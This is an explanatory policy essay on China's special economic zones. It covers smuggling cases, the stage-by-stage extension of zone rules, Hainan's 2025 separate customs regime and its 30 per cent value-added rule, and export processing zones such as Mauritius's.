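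Investigators suspected that the network sent goods through Hong Kong and then by ship to Xiamen. Navy vessels reportedly escorted some cargoes. Lai paid officials for their loyalty. A local source told Time that he gave visiting mainland officials the same amount whatever their rank, so if one retired or lost his post, Lai would already have ties to the subordinate who took over. A lawyer in the city said that when trade officials seized a load of Lai's cigarettes, he telephoned a friend in the army, who sent soldiers to recover it and beat up the officials.

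Lai's smuggled oil was also much cheaper than legal oil. At one point it sold for half the official price and supplied a sizeable part of the market in Fujian province. After the crackdown began, a Xiamen taxi driver complained that petrol prices had gone up and could not see what was wrong with selling smuggled fuel.

Yuanhua also operated in a special economic zone, but its smuggling worked differently from Hainan's. Hainan's organisations imported goods under zone privileges and sold them outside the area where those privileges applied. Yuanhua mostly brought goods in from abroad past customs officers it had bribed, which was a failure of the first line. The case is strong evidence that bribery can defeat a border. But smuggling was common all along the Chinese coast at the time, inside and outside the zones, so the case does little to show that Xiamen's special rules caused it.

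The case also contradicted Funke's forecast that the Hainan scandal would make officials alert enough to prevent anything similar. Lai fled abroad after the police chief reportedly warned him. Canada deported him in 2011, and a court in Xiamen sentenced him to life imprisonment the following year.

Adding inspectors can create new opportunities for abuse. The 1985 State Council bulletin that listed the regulatory tax also carried a circular against unauthorised highway checkpoints. Local units had been setting these up, sometimes with people impersonating officials, and the number of offences that drivers could be made to pay for had grown to more than 20. The circular allowed drivers to refuse inspection by anyone who did not show identification.

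### Illicit trade through free zones elsewhere

In duty-free zones in other countries, a trader can bring in a container, repack or relabel the contents and send them on, making it hard for customs officers at the destination to tell where the goods came from. The host country's customs service may have little reason to inspect the goods because they never formally enter the country.

In 2018 the OECD and the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) used customs seizure data to estimate that each additional free trade zone in an economy is associated with a 5.9 per cent rise in the value of its counterfeit exports. This correlation may partly reflect other factors, since a country with busy ports and a lot of light manufacturing may both build more zones and export more fakes. Seizure data also depend on where officers choose to search. The finding is consistent with how the zones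 work, but it does not predict the effect of one new zone. The OECD followed up in 2019 by recommending that governments give customs officers access to their zones and require proper records of the goods inside.

A neighbouring country has fewer options because it cannot inspect or close a zone outside its borders. Colombia has long complained about cheap goods arriving from Panama's Colón free zone. In 2013 it introduced a special tariff on clothing and shoes, which was later highest for goods declared at very low prices. Colombia argued that traders were understating prices to launder money. Panama challenged the tariff at the World Trade Organization and largely won in 2016.

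### Did smuggling push China towards opening?

China responded to smuggling in 1985 by raising the tariff, adding a second tax and taking back control of foreign exchange, even though widespread smuggling might seem to make a tariff pointless and lead a government to abandon it.

In the short term this made smuggling more attractive, as the car example shows, and did not immediately stop legal imports. In October 1985, television imports were 260 per cent higher than a year earlier and car imports 218 per cent higher, perhaps because some of the shipments had been ordered earlier. The government responded with further restrictions on consumer goods. When it tightened quotas and tariffs again some years later, the Los Angeles Times described a boom market for Hong Kong's smugglers.

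The government kept Hainan's privileges but made imports more expensive for the whole country. Funke thinks the affair had exposed how easily people could abuse the reforms, but that withdrawing them would have stifled the first real signs of growth. Foreign partners had invested $120 million on the island in 1984, far more than in the previous four years combined.

Politics also gives a reason to doubt that leakage leads to opening. Smugglers and the officials they pay profit from the price gap, so a lower tariff would cut their income. The firms that lose to smugglers often want stricter enforcement rather than free trade. By one account, angry state oil companies were the first to raise the alarm about Lai.

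A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. When more goods escape a tariff, a government gives up less revenue by cutting it and has to spend more to collect what remains. Time reported that, by some estimates, smuggling was costing China as much as $12 billion a year in unpaid tariffs around 2000. Such losses could strengthen the case of officials who already wanted lower tariffs, but they could equally justify buying more patrol boats.

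## How did China extend zone rules to the rest of the country?

China set up its first four zones in 1980, and a national tax law ended their 15 per cent company tax rate in 2008. Between those years, the government gave one group of places after another terms close to those of the zones, and it extended individual zone rules to the rest of the country one at a time. Both processes stalled or went backwards in 1982, in 1985 and again after 1989.

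### Chen Yun's case against more zones

China chose the zones' sites cautiously. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Bulletin Number Five 1985* mentions a belief that the zones were a "foreign" system and did not belong near large cities. On a remote site, officials could more easily control who came and went and limit the effects on neighbouring regions.

A high-level meeting in Beijing at the end of June 1981 discussed how to extend the zones' preferences for foreign investors, according to *China Economic Developments Monthly Notes* (1981). Provincial leaders elsewhere wanted zones of their own. Chen Yun, a veteran party leader highly influential in economic policy, opposed this. In a talk from early 1982, printed in *Selected Works of Chen Yun* (2020), he warned that if every province got a zone, foreign capitalists and Chinese speculators would "come out boldly" to profiteer. He said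 the existing zones should first review their own experience.

That February the leadership called officials from Guangdong and Fujian to a conference. Wang Shuo (2013), in *The Success or Failure of China's Special Economic Zones*, recounts that Chen Yun had a paper sent to every province on the origins of the foreign concessions, the districts of Chinese cities that foreign powers had once run. He added a note telling officials to watch for the same problem in the zones. Deng Xiaoping disliked the tone of the conference but deliberately kept silent. *From Public Critique to Secret Assistance*, a study of the dispute, argues that the party's discipline commission, which Chen Yun headed, then used a campaign against smuggling as a pretext to attack Guangdong.

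Chen Yun was willing to keep the zones and markets, but within limits set by the state plan. In December 1982 he compared the economy to a bird and the plan to a cage, saying that the bird would die if held in the hand but fly away without a cage. He added that planners should adjust the cage to suit the bird, and that the cage could extend across provinces and even continents. On this view he could accept four zones under central supervision, but a zone in every province would have let the provinces, rather than central planners, decide how much freedom to give markets.

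### Fourteen cities, three deltas and a retreat

Deng toured three of the zones in early 1984 and came back in favour of expansion. In *Make a Success of Special Economic Zones and Open More Cities* (1984), a talk to senior colleagues that February, he suggested opening more ports, such as Dalian and Qingdao, with similar policies. "We wouldn't call them special economic zones," he said. Avoiding that name probably made the proposal more acceptable to colleagues who had just refused to create more zones.

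That spring the government opened 14 coastal cities, including Shanghai, Tianjin and Guangzhou. Each could mark out a development zone where foreign-invested factories paid the 15 per cent rate. In February 1985 the government announced that it would open three river deltas: the Yangtze, the Pearl, and the area around Xiamen, Zhangzhou and Quanzhou. Beijing Review (1985), the government's English-language weekly, listed 11 cities and some 50 surrounding counties to open first, and forecast that the policy would spread along the whole east coast and then inland.

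The deltas received weaker terms than the zones. Many foreign-invested firms there paid a fifth less income tax, which cut the standard rate for joint ventures from 30 to 24 per cent. Large, slow projects and those in energy, transport or advanced technology paid 15 per cent. The same factory could therefore be taxed at three different rates, depending on its location in China.

In the same month a Hong Kong scholar, Chen Wenhong, published an attack on Shenzhen in the magazine *Wide Angle*. The zone was officially meant to rely mainly on industry, foreign capital and exports. Chen argued that it had met none of these aims and had prospered by selling imported goods to the rest of China. He concluded that any lessons for the coastal cities were mostly about what to avoid. Another contributor replied that it was unfair to judge a five-year-old zone against a long-term target.

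If Chen Wenhong was right that Shenzhen's traders made their money from the price gap, extending the zone's low duties to the whole country would wipe out their profits.

Shenzhen also depended on state banks, whose loans paid for 44 per cent of its construction in 1984. In April 1985 Vice-Premier Yao Yilin said the zone could not live on "blood transfusions" for ever and that it was time to pull out the needle. By then the country was short of foreign currency, and the Hainan car affair had embarrassed the zones' supporters.

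In July 1985 the State Council decided to give priority to four of the 14 open cities (Shanghai, Tianjin, Dalian and Guangzhou). The other ten were to sign foreign contracts more slowly. When foreign observers predicted that China would cut the number of open cities to four, Beijing Review called this a misunderstanding and insisted that the ten "will remain open". They kept their legal status, but the slower pace of contracts was a setback for them.

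By then Deng had called Shenzhen an experiment, and the foreign press took this as a sign of retreat. In August he explained that the zone policy was correct and that the zones were still an experiment, and he saw no contradiction between the two. He added that China's whole opening was also an experiment.

The retreat went further inside the zones. Wang Shuo reports that by the end of 1985 government departments had issued 41 documents stating that the zones were not exempt from their rules. This applied the rest of the country's rules to the zones, instead of extending zone rules to the rest of the country. Liang Xiang, Shenzhen's mayor and party secretary, lost both posts. In 1986 the city stopped or postponed 804 construction projects, including 51 towers of more than 18 storeys.

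Shenzhen recovered quickly. The government loosened credit from the second quarter of 1986, and as the Japanese and Taiwanese currencies rose, orders flooded into Hong Kong and on to Shenzhen's factories. In August 1985, Beijing Review had reported that Shenzhen exported just 20 per cent of its products. A government report in February 1987 put the share at 45 per cent of the industrial goods the zone produced itself, although the two figures may not cover quite the same goods. That June, Deng said that the decision to set up the zones had been not only correct but successful.

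Wang Shuo thinks national economic policy largely determined how far Shenzhen could change course. If so, Deng's verdict and the pessimism of 1985 both depended partly on a credit cycle.

### Hainan, Pudong and the southern tour

In 1988 the government made Hainan a province and the fifth special economic zone, as recorded in a survey of the zones by Ji Chongwei, an economist at the State Council's Development Research Centre. Hainan was by far the largest zone. That year the government also opened the Liaodong and Shandong peninsulas, as Beijing Review had forecast.

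After the army crushed the protests in June 1989, conservatives gained influence and Western governments imposed sanctions. Deng and his allies turned to Shanghai. In April 1990 the government announced that it would develop Pudong, an area of farmland and old industry across the river from the city centre. Foreign-invested factories there paid 15 per cent tax, and a bonded zone at Waigaoqiao let traders store imported goods duty-free. Again the government did not call it a "special economic zone". Deng later said that leaving Shanghai out of the zones in 1980 had been one of his biggest mistakes.

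In January and February 1992 Deng, who was 87 and held no formal office, travelled to Wuchang, Shenzhen, Zhuhai and Shanghai. He told local officials that Shenzhen's main lesson was to dare to break new ground, and attacked those who feared that foreign investment would bring capitalism. Later that year the State Council opened cities along the Yangtze, cities along the land borders and the capitals of inland provinces. In October a party congress made a "socialist market economy" the national goal.

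Local governments responded by marking out thousands of development zones, many without permission. In 1993 the State Council ordered a clean-up. Chen Yun's warning about speculators had been reasonable, at least for land.

China cut the tariffs that had created the price gap between the zones and the rest of the country. Its average tariff fell from about 43 per cent in 1992 to about 15 per cent in 2001, the year it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). Most of the reduction came before entry, while China was negotiating its terms. The accession agreement required China to apply its trade rules uniformly and to charge the normal duties on foreign goods and components moving from special areas into the rest of the country.

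The tariff on imported cars fell from 120 per cent in 1985 to 25 per cent by July 2006, which reduced the incentive to smuggle them. Leaving other taxes aside, a $10,000 car would have sold for $12,500 with the tariff paid. With the same crossing cost, capture rate and fine as in the earlier example, the expected penalty would be $2,250, and the smuggler would lose $750 on each car instead of making $7,800.

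### Which rules spread?

The government treated the zones' rules differently, as four of them show.

| Rule | Where it was tried | When it became national | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full foreign ownership | The four zones, from 1980 | 1986, with conditions | The rule spread |
| Labour contracts | Shenzhen, early 1980s | 1986 for new state workers, 1995 for nearly all employees | The rule spread |
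| Sale of land-use rights | Shenzhen, 1987 | 1988 in the constitution, 1990 in detailed rules | The rule spread |
| 15 per cent company tax | The four zones, from 1980 | Never; 25 per cent from 2008 | The government withdrew the privilege |

A national law had allowed joint ventures with foreign firms since 1979, but the zones also let foreigners own a whole company. The American firm 3M obtained the same right in Shanghai in 1984. A 1986 law extended it nationwide to firms that used advanced technology or exported most of what they made. The government dropped that requirement in 2000, shortly before China joined the WTO.

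**Labour contracts.** Outside the zones, state enterprises took the workers labour bureaus assigned them and usually kept them for life. The zones used contracts that either side could end. Beijing Review reported that by August 1985 many parts of the country had adopted Shenzhen's labour contracts, along with its competitive bidding for building work. From October 1986, state enterprises nationwide had to hire new workers on contracts. Existing workers kept their permanent jobs until a national labour law took effect in 1995.

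**Land-use rights.** The state owned all urban land, and the constitution banned anyone from selling or leasing it. Shenzhen's officials found ways round this almost from the start. *Learning from Shenzhen* (O'Donnell, Wong and Bach, 2017) describes an agreement of January 1980 between the local housing authority and a Hong Kong investor, Liu Tianjiu, to build a private housing estate. The city would take 85 per cent of the profit and Liu 15 per cent. The authority needed the money. An official had estimated that developing four square kilometres would cost a billion yuan, but the central government had budgeted only 30 million. The city did not give such deals a legal basis until November 1982.

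In December 1987 Shenzhen publicly auctioned the right to use an 8,588-square-metre plot for 50 years, and the winning bid was 5.25 million yuan. The state still owned the land, and the buyer got a lease that it could resell. Four months later the national legislature amended the constitution to allow land-use rights to be transferred, and in 1990 the State Council issued detailed rules for cities across the country.

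**Company tax.** By the mid-1990s the standard rate was 33 per cent for Chinese and foreign firms alike, but foreign-invested firms in favoured places paid 24 or 15 per cent. The law that took effect in January 2008 set one rate of 25 per cent. For a firm with a taxable profit of 1 million yuan, the change worked out as follows:

- In Shenzhen, its tax rose from 150,000 to 250,000 yuan, an increase of two-thirds.
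- In an ordinary inland city, its tax fell from 330,000 to 250,000 yuan, a cut of about a quarter.

The government phased in the increase for existing firms, which paid 18 per cent in 2008 and reached the full rate in 2012. High-technology firms anywhere in China could still pay 15 per cent. Some tax breaks still depended on location. New high-technology firms in the five zones and Pudong got a temporary tax holiday, and in 2014 the government brought back a 15 per cent rate for chosen industries in Qianhai, a district of Shenzhen.

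Foreign exchange rules changed in a similar way to company tax. Wang Shuo notes that from 1989 the zones had to hand over 20 per cent of their export earnings in foreign currency, which put them on the same footing as other regions.

The zone rules that spread gave permission to do something, such as hire workers on contract. Contract hiring is just as useful to a Shenzhen factory when inland factories do it too. A low tax rate, however, attracts investors partly because other places tax more, so the zones would have lost that advantage if everyone had received the same rate.

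Some permissions granted in the zones did not spread to the rest of the country. From 1983, residents of Shekou, an industrial district in western Shenzhen, elected their management committee every two years and held a confidence vote each year. Turnout was 84 per cent in 1986. The government never made such votes a national rule, and in the late 1980s the leadership became much less tolerant of political experiments.

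### The Shanghai list

The most orderly extension of zone rules began with the Shanghai free trade zone, which opened in September 2013. It covered less than 29 square kilometres and included the old bonded zone at Waigaoqiao. Until then, every foreign company investing in China had needed official approval for its project. For the new zone, the authorities published a "negative list" of restricted activities. A foreign investor whose business was not on the list only had to register it, as a Chinese investor would.

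The list became national policy in five steps:

1. In August 2013 China's legislature suspended the approval rules in three foreign investment laws, inside the zone only and for three years.
2. The city published the first list, with 190 restrictions.
3. In 2015 the government applied a shorter list to new free trade zones in Guangdong, Tianjin and Fujian as well.
4. On 1 October 2016, as the three years ran out, it replaced approval with registration across the country for investments outside the restricted sectors.
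5. In 2018 it issued a national negative list with 48 restrictions. A foreign investment law that took effect in 2020 made the system permanent.

The falling number of restrictions exaggerates how much China opened. The first revision, in 2014, cut the list from 190 entries to 139. By the government's count, only 14 of the 51 removed entries were real openings. Officials dropped another 14 because those rules restricted Chinese firms equally, and reclassification eliminated the other 23. The change from approval to registration probably mattered more than the early cuts. The 2024 edition of the national list has 29 entries, none in manufacturing.

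### Did Beijing direct the experiments?

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann has the best-known explanation of how such trials became national policy. In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008), he calls the process "experimentation under hierarchy". Local officials try out a policy, often one devised locally, and often with the backing of a patron in the leadership. If senior leaders like the result, they name the place as a model, send other officials to study it and approve more trial sites. Eventually ministries turn the practice into national regulation. Party officials call this moving "from point to surface", a phrase that goes back to the land reforms of the revolutionary period.

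Heilmann found that the method worked well where political elites could benefit from supporting new businesses. It largely failed to produce social goods, which would have needed public scrutiny and strict central enforcement. The Shanghai list fits his account closely, since the legislature set an end date for the trial. The 1980s fit less well, because Shenzhen's officials made their housing deal with Liu before anyone had written a rule for them to test.

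Chen, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, argue that many reforms spread without central direction. Their evidence comes from more than 4,800 volumes of local gazetteers, the official chronicles that Chinese counties publish. They extracted 1.8 million events from 1976 to 2005 and searched them for signs of 25 major reforms. They then gave each reform a score that combines two measurements:

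- **Early adopters.** What share of the counties that eventually adopted the reform did so before Beijing gave even partial consent?
- **The biggest jump.** How sharply did adoption accelerate in a single year? A sudden jump suggests an order from above.

A reform scores high if many counties adopted it early and it spread smoothly, which means that it came from below. Household farming, in which families contracted land from the commune and kept what they grew above a quota, had the highest score, 3.03. About 10 per cent of counties had begun it in 1978, while the party still banned it, and nearly 70 per cent had done so by 1980. The tax-sharing reform of 1994 had the lowest score, −2.87. No county recorded it before Beijing chose the first test sites in 1992, and nearly half had adopted it by 1994.

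The reforms connected with the zones fall between these extremes. Labour contracts rank ninth of the 25, with a score of 0.61. Land-use reform ranks 14th (−0.03), and foreign investment and special economic zones, which Chen and colleagues count as one reform, rank 18th (−0.78). They classify the top quarter as bottom-up, and none of these three reforms is in it. Their study therefore strongly challenges the idea that Beijing directed China's reforms in general, but only weakly challenges the idea that it directed those connected with the zones.

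Visits by national leaders support the same conclusion. Members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, tended to stay away from counties that were starting bottom-up reforms and to visit them two years later. They visited the sites of centrally sponsored reforms before and during the trial. Counties far from a railway were more likely to start reforms from below. Shenzhen, by contrast, was on the main railway line to Hong Kong, and the whole leadership was watching it.

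The county data have two weaknesses here. Most compilers wrote up the early reforms in the 1990s, when they already knew which ones officials had come to favour, and they may have given their own counties too much credit. The score also treats the creation of a zone as a single event, which could hardly happen without permission, so it misses cases where officials inside an approved zone went beyond what Beijing had approved, as Shenzhen's did with land. It seems that in the early zones the central government chose the places, while local officials chose many of the rules and sought approval afterwards.

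*Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traced 115,679 policy keywords through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80 per cent of new policy ideas first appeared in local documents, and Beijing eventually took up nearly a quarter of these. A policy's spread depended partly on the politician who had started it. When that politician left office, adoption elsewhere fell by about 40 per cent. Local officials have had less room to try out new policies in recent years.

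Beijing tightened its control over local policy from 2013, soon after Xi Jinping became party leader. The share of top-down policies in local programmes rose by about 30 per cent, and local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word. Before 2013, officials who introduced more new policies than others were more likely to be promoted. That advantage then disappeared, and promotion went more often to those who carried out central orders quickly and thoroughly.

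Luo and colleagues estimate that this shift cost about 400 billion yuan in lost output because top-down industrial policies suited local conditions less well, for example by promoting wind farms in provinces with little wind. The estimate covers industrial policy, which depends heavily on geography. Central control may do less harm with a rule such as the negative list, because it needs much less local adjustment and investors benefit from having the same list in every province.

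## Can a zone open to the world while its border with home stays guarded?

On 18 December 2025 China began running the whole island of Hainan as a separate customs area. Goods from abroad now enter more freely at the first line, and ordinary customs rules apply at the second line, where goods leave for the mainland. Officials call the change *fengguan*, roughly "sealing the customs border", although it loosened the border with the rest of the world. The sea separates Hainan from the mainland, so its second line doesn't need a fence as Shenzhen's did. Customs officers check mainland-bound goods at ten ports, and travellers don't need a border pass.

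Xinhua, the state news agency, reports in *Hainan FTP construction gains further steam* (2026) that the second line is meant to ensure fairness and prevent smuggling. Fairness presumably means fairness to mainland firms that still pay the tariff. Hainan's own organisations had shown why smuggling controls were needed in 1984–85, when they resold imported cars on the mainland.

### Who can import without tax

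The main privilege is that eligible companies and public institutions pay no import duty, import value-added tax (VAT) or consumption tax on a list of zero-tariff goods. At the launch, the list grew from about 1,900 items to 6,600, or from 21 to 74 per cent of all tariff lines, according to Yicai Global's *Hainan's Tariff-Free Imports Double in First Months of Special Customs Operation*. More than 12,000 organisations qualified by late November 2026, Hainan Daily reported.

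Individuals do not qualify for zero-tariff imports. China Briefing's *Hainan to Launch Independent Customs Operations Dec 18* explains that an eligible firm must pay the import taxes if it passes zero-tariff goods, or products made from them, to an ineligible firm or an individual on the island. For example, a factory that imports an oven tax-free must pay the taxes if it sells the oven to a local family. Hainan therefore has a third boundary, between those who qualify and everyone else.

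Zero-tariff imports totalled nearly 2.65 billion yuan between the launch and 31 May 2026. Xinhua's *Hainan FTP sees zero-tariff imports surge 120 pct* (2026) reports an increase of 120 per cent from a year earlier, while Hainan Daily's report on the same press conference gives 112 per cent.

Zero-tariff imports grew fast but were equal to only about 1.5 per cent of Hainan's total goods trade in the same period, which was 173.98 billion yuan. Hainan Daily also reports that tax-free goods made up 77 per cent of all imports in the relevant tariff lines, which implies that total imports in those lines were only about 3.4 billion yuan. Although the list covers three-quarters of all tariff lines, the goods imported under them are a very small part of the island's trade. Much of the rest is presumably exports, bonded goods and imports that already carried no tariff.

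The tax relief on these imports was 440 million yuan, or 17 per cent of their value. Most of that was probably VAT, which China normally charges at 13 per cent, with tariffs a smaller part. An Italian-owned drug company in Haikou saved about 1.3 million yuan in tariffs, or 8 per cent of the price, on a packaging line it imported for 16 million yuan.

### The 30 per cent rule

Under the General Administration of Customs' rules of July 2025, a factory in Hainan that imports materials tax-free can sell its products on the mainland without paying import tariff if it adds at least 30 per cent to the materials' value in Hainan. The firm must also register in Hainan and work in an industry that the government encourages there. It still owes import VAT and any consumption tax.

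The official formula, slightly shortened, is:

value added = (sale price − imported inputs − domestic inputs) ÷ (imported inputs + domestic inputs)

The sale price is what the mainland buyer pays. The cost of imported inputs includes freight and insurance to the Chinese port, and domestic inputs count at their delivered price without VAT. The rest of the sale price (wages, rent, profit) is value added. The formula divides value added by the cost of inputs, so 30 per cent is equivalent to about 23 per cent of the sale price.

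Firms can leave recognised Hainan products out of their domestic inputs. By mid-2026 the province had recognised six, including rubber, coffee beans and coconuts. Suppose a factory makes rubber thread from imported latex and mainland chemicals. The prices here are invented:

| | Batch A | Batch B | Batch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported latex | 60,000 yuan | 60,000 yuan | 50,000 yuan |
| Mainland chemicals | 20,000 yuan | 20,000 yuan | 20,000 yuan |
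| Hainan latex (not counted) | none | none | 10,000 yuan |
| Sale price | 100,000 yuan | 108,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |
| Value added | 20,000 ÷ 80,000 = 25% | 28,000 ÷ 80,000 = 35% | 30,000 ÷ 70,000 = 43% |
| Result | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Batches A and C cost the same to make and sell for the same price. C passes because the factory bought an eighth of its materials from local plantations.

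The threshold also gives firms a reason to misstate prices. If customs charged a 10 per cent tariff on the latex in batch A, the factory would owe 6,000 yuan. It could avoid the tariff by raising its price by 4,000 yuan, which would bring the batch to exactly the 30 per cent threshold. If the buyer were the factory's own mainland subsidiary, the higher price would cost the group very little.

Customs officers therefore need to know what happens inside the factory as well as what is in the truck. Haikou Customs, the island's customs office, requires firms to link their business software to its own system and to store imported inputs and the resulting products separately from other goods. Firms outside the bonded zones must also install video cameras that customs can watch, unless they have the highest customs credit rating. Before goods leave, the firm declares its figures, and the system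 issues a confirmation code if the value added is at least 30 per cent. Officers then spot-check prices, and a false declaration can lead to prosecution. In 1986 customs had the power to station staff in Shenzhen's factories for much the same purpose.

Goods under tariff quotas, which in China include sugar and grain, do not qualify however much value a firm adds. Neither do goods subject to anti-dumping or retaliatory duties. The rule also excludes trivial processing, such as diluting, relabelling, repackaging, shelling or simple cutting.

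### How much the rule has been worth

By 31 May 2026 firms had sold 580 million yuan of goods to the mainland under the rule and saved 30.25 million yuan in tariffs, an average of 5.2 per cent of the sale price. Haikou Net's *Domestic sales under Hainan's value-added tariff exemption exceed 12.1 billion yuan in five years* (2026) reports 680 million yuan in sales and 39.48 million yuan in tariffs saved by 30 June, or 5.8 per cent.

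A price gap of 5 or 6 per cent leaves little profit for a smuggler, and is much smaller than the gap on cars in 1985. However, the average is low partly because the rule excludes many of the goods with the highest duties. The average also expresses the saving as a share of the finished product's price. In the latex example, a 10 per cent tariff on the raw material comes to only 6 per cent of the price of the thread, so someone who diverted the raw latex would gain more in proportion.

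The new regime looks less successful in the five-year totals than in the half-year ones. The government first tried the rule in July 2021 at Yangpu, a bonded port in the north-west of the island. The pilot's terms were stricter, and a firm had to earn more than 60 per cent of its income from an encouraged industry. From then until the launch, firms sold goods worth about 11.4 billion yuan under the rule, or roughly 2.6 billion a year. Since the launch, sales have run at about 1.3 billion yuan a year, half the earlier rate, even though the government had relaxed the conditions. A few large users could account for the drop, but the published totals do not show them separately.

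Firms had also made little use of the new options by the end of June. Two had sold products made from zero-tariff materials, for about 1.2 million yuan in total. Three had used the allowance for Hainan products, for 28.4 million yuan. One supplier had passed its added value on to a customer, which the new rules allow so that two factories can reach 30 per cent together.

Until November 2026, the exemption let a drug factory in Haikou send pills to Guangzhou free of tariff, but the factory owed tariff on the imported ingredients if it sold the same pills to an ineligible buyer on the island. On 2 November three provincial departments extended the 30 per cent rule to sales on the island. The first firm to benefit sold medicine worth 539,500 yuan the next day and, Xinhua reported, saved 2,356 yuan, or 0.4 per cent of the sale's value.

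### Duty-free shopping and resale

Travellers carry far more untaxed goods out of Hainan in their luggage than these factories send out by truck. Duty-free sales between the launch and 31 May came to 20.34 billion yuan, about 35 times the sales under the 30 per cent rule.

Duty-free shopping on the island is much older than the new customs regime. A traveller leaving Hainan can buy up to 100,000 yuan of duty-free goods a year, in 47 categories. Since November 2025, residents who have left the island at least once in a calendar year can buy certain goods as often as they like for the rest of that year and take them straight home. Haikou Customs recorded 33.45 billion yuan of sales in the first year of these terms, up 13.8 per cent on the year before, and 4.88 million shopper visits.

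A shopper who buys an item costing more than 50,000 yuan, such as a watch, can take it away immediately by leaving a deposit equal to the tax. The shopper gets the deposit back after customs officers inspect the item at the airport. The officers can confirm that the watch has left Hainan with its buyer, but they cannot tell whether the buyer will sell it in Guangdong a day later.

A court case described in Ziniu News's *Hired to lead couriers buying duty-free goods for resale* (2026) shows how people exploit this. A smuggler known as "Number Two" paid a man surnamed Chen, from Xuwen, the mainland county across the strait, to recruit couriers, meet them at the ferry port and take them to Haikou. The couriers bought the goods "Number Two" had ordered with his money and carried them back to Xuwen, where Chen handed them to his contacts. Between October 2021 and August 2024 the group moved goods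 worth 8.34 million yuan and evaded 2.12 million yuan in tax. The court gave Chen a suspended three-year sentence and a fine of 100,000 yuan.

The evaded tax was about 25 per cent of the goods' value, roughly five times the average saving under the 30 per cent rule. Couriers could cross the second line for the price of a ferry ticket. Each carried what an ordinary tourist could lawfully carry, so a bag search would not have exposed the scheme, and investigators instead pieced it together from ferry bookings, shopping records and mobile payments. Because of the annual limit, the group would have needed at least 21 couriers even if each had bought the full 100,000 yuan of goods in each of the four calendar years.

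Chen's offences all took place before December 2025, so they don't show whether resale has grown under the new regime. Xinhua's *2026 joint meeting on anti-smuggling trials held in Sanya* (2026) reports that judges from Hainan, Guangdong and Guangxi met in September to compare smuggling cases since the regime's launch. They discussed draft guidance on trying cases of organised duty-free buying, and a proposal to consult on sentences so that similar cases receive similar punishments in different provinces. The report doesn't give the number of cases.

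Provincial officials said in June that they were routinely cracking down on this kind of buying and that smuggling had created no ["systemic risk"](#). This is the government's assessment of its own border controls, and the published account includes no data on seizures or prosecutions and no estimate of undetected trade to check it against.

### Vehicles with a time limit

Vehicles pose a different problem, because operators have good reasons to send a truck or tour bus to the mainland and back. The Ministry of Finance's *The Zero-Tariff Policy for Transport Vehicles and Yachts* (2020) allowed only transport and tourism firms registered in Hainan to import vehicles tariff-free, and only for use in their business. A vehicle could spend up to 120 days a year on the mainland, not counting direct trips to and from the island. Yachts had to stay within the province.

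A firm needed customs approval to transfer a vehicle, and if the new owner did not qualify, the import taxes became due in full. These terms would have ruled out the car trade of 1984. The notice covered the period before the new customs regime began, so it shows how officials approached the problem but may not describe the current law.

### Will Hainan's rules apply elsewhere?

Nearly all the evidence on Hainan's first year comes from the government or state media, and the figures are not always consistent. On 26 November Wang Fengli, a senior official in the office that runs the free trade port, said the number of new companies had risen by 71.1 per cent since the launch. Two days later the province put the increase at 61.1 per cent. Registrations are also a weak measure of activity. One aircraft-leasing business told Xinhua that it had 15 project companies under a single management company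 in Haikou, partly to use the island's 15 per cent income tax. Xinhua also quotes a PwC tax adviser who sees lasting growth, but PwC has an interest in that view because it sells advice to investors.

Officials present Hainan as an example for the rest of the country. In November 2026 inspectors from the national legislature reported that its "demonstration effect" was growing, according to Xinhua's *Hainan FTP law implementation yields positive results* (2026). Wang said that the port had produced 197 institutional innovations and that national bodies had recognised 93 of them. But recognising an innovation does not mean adopting it, and neither statement commits Beijing to extending Hainan's zero-tariff list to mainland firms.

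The 30 per cent rule has spread, but only to other places with a second line. In January 2024, between the Yangpu pilot and the island-wide launch, the General Administration of Customs issued a version for Hengqin, a zone next to Macao. If the rule applied to the whole country, China would drop the tariff on imported materials whenever a Chinese factory added enough value to them. That would be a large tariff cut, and Hainan's factories would lose their advantage over those in Guangdong.

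Medicine is a better example of Hainan's results affecting the mainland. Hospitals in Boao Lecheng, a medical zone on the island's east coast, can use foreign drugs and devices before national regulators approve them. Companies can then use data from those patients to support applications for nationwide approval. Xinhua credits this route with speeding up the approval of several products, including Cosela, which protects bone marrow during chemotherapy. Cosela's price fell from more than $1,400 a vial abroad to 466 yuan after a company began making it in Haikou. But the drug also joined the national insurance list, which usually requires a negotiated price cut, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from Hainan's special rules.

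## Which export processing zones changed the wider economy, and which stayed enclaves?

Many governments built export processing zones to promote exports without changing their tariffs. In *The potential for export processing zones*, the economist Peter Warr explains that most of the Asian countries that set up zones around 1970 already had protected manufacturers with a lot of political influence. A zone gave exporters cheap inputs while leaving those manufacturers' protection in place. China described its zones as trials for the whole country, but few of these governments did, so their zones usually stayed separate from the wider economy.

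### Mauritius kept a zone and a high tariff for decades

*Impacts of Special Economic Zones* (2009), a review by EPAR, a policy research group at the University of Washington, dates the Mauritian EPZ law to 1970. The island had been independent for two years, sugar made up 75 per cent of its exports, and more than a fifth of its workers were unemployed. The zone was a legal status open to factories anywhere on the island, rather than a fenced area.

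*Planned Obsolescence?* (2011), Claude Baissac's chapter in a World Bank book on zones, gives two accounts of where the idea for Mauritius's zone came from. In one, the idea began with José Poncini, a Swiss-Mauritian businessman who got permission in 1965 to assemble watch jewels from duty-free parts as long as he exported them. In the other, a professor named Lim Fat proposed a zone after visiting Taiwan in 1969. The foreign minister, Gaëtan Duval, pushed for a zone because he wanted jobs for the Creole minority. Prime Minister Seewoosagur Ramgoolam preferred to replace imports with local products and had to be persuaded. Sugar producers feared that a zone would make labour scarcer and more expensive, and the left-wing opposition did not want closer ties to world capitalism.

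The first investors were mainly Hong Kong firms that wanted to use the island's access to the European market. By 1985 the EPZ had overtaken sugar as the largest exporter and employer. By 1989 it had nearly 90,000 workers, and unemployment had fallen from over 14 per cent in 1984 to under 3 per cent.

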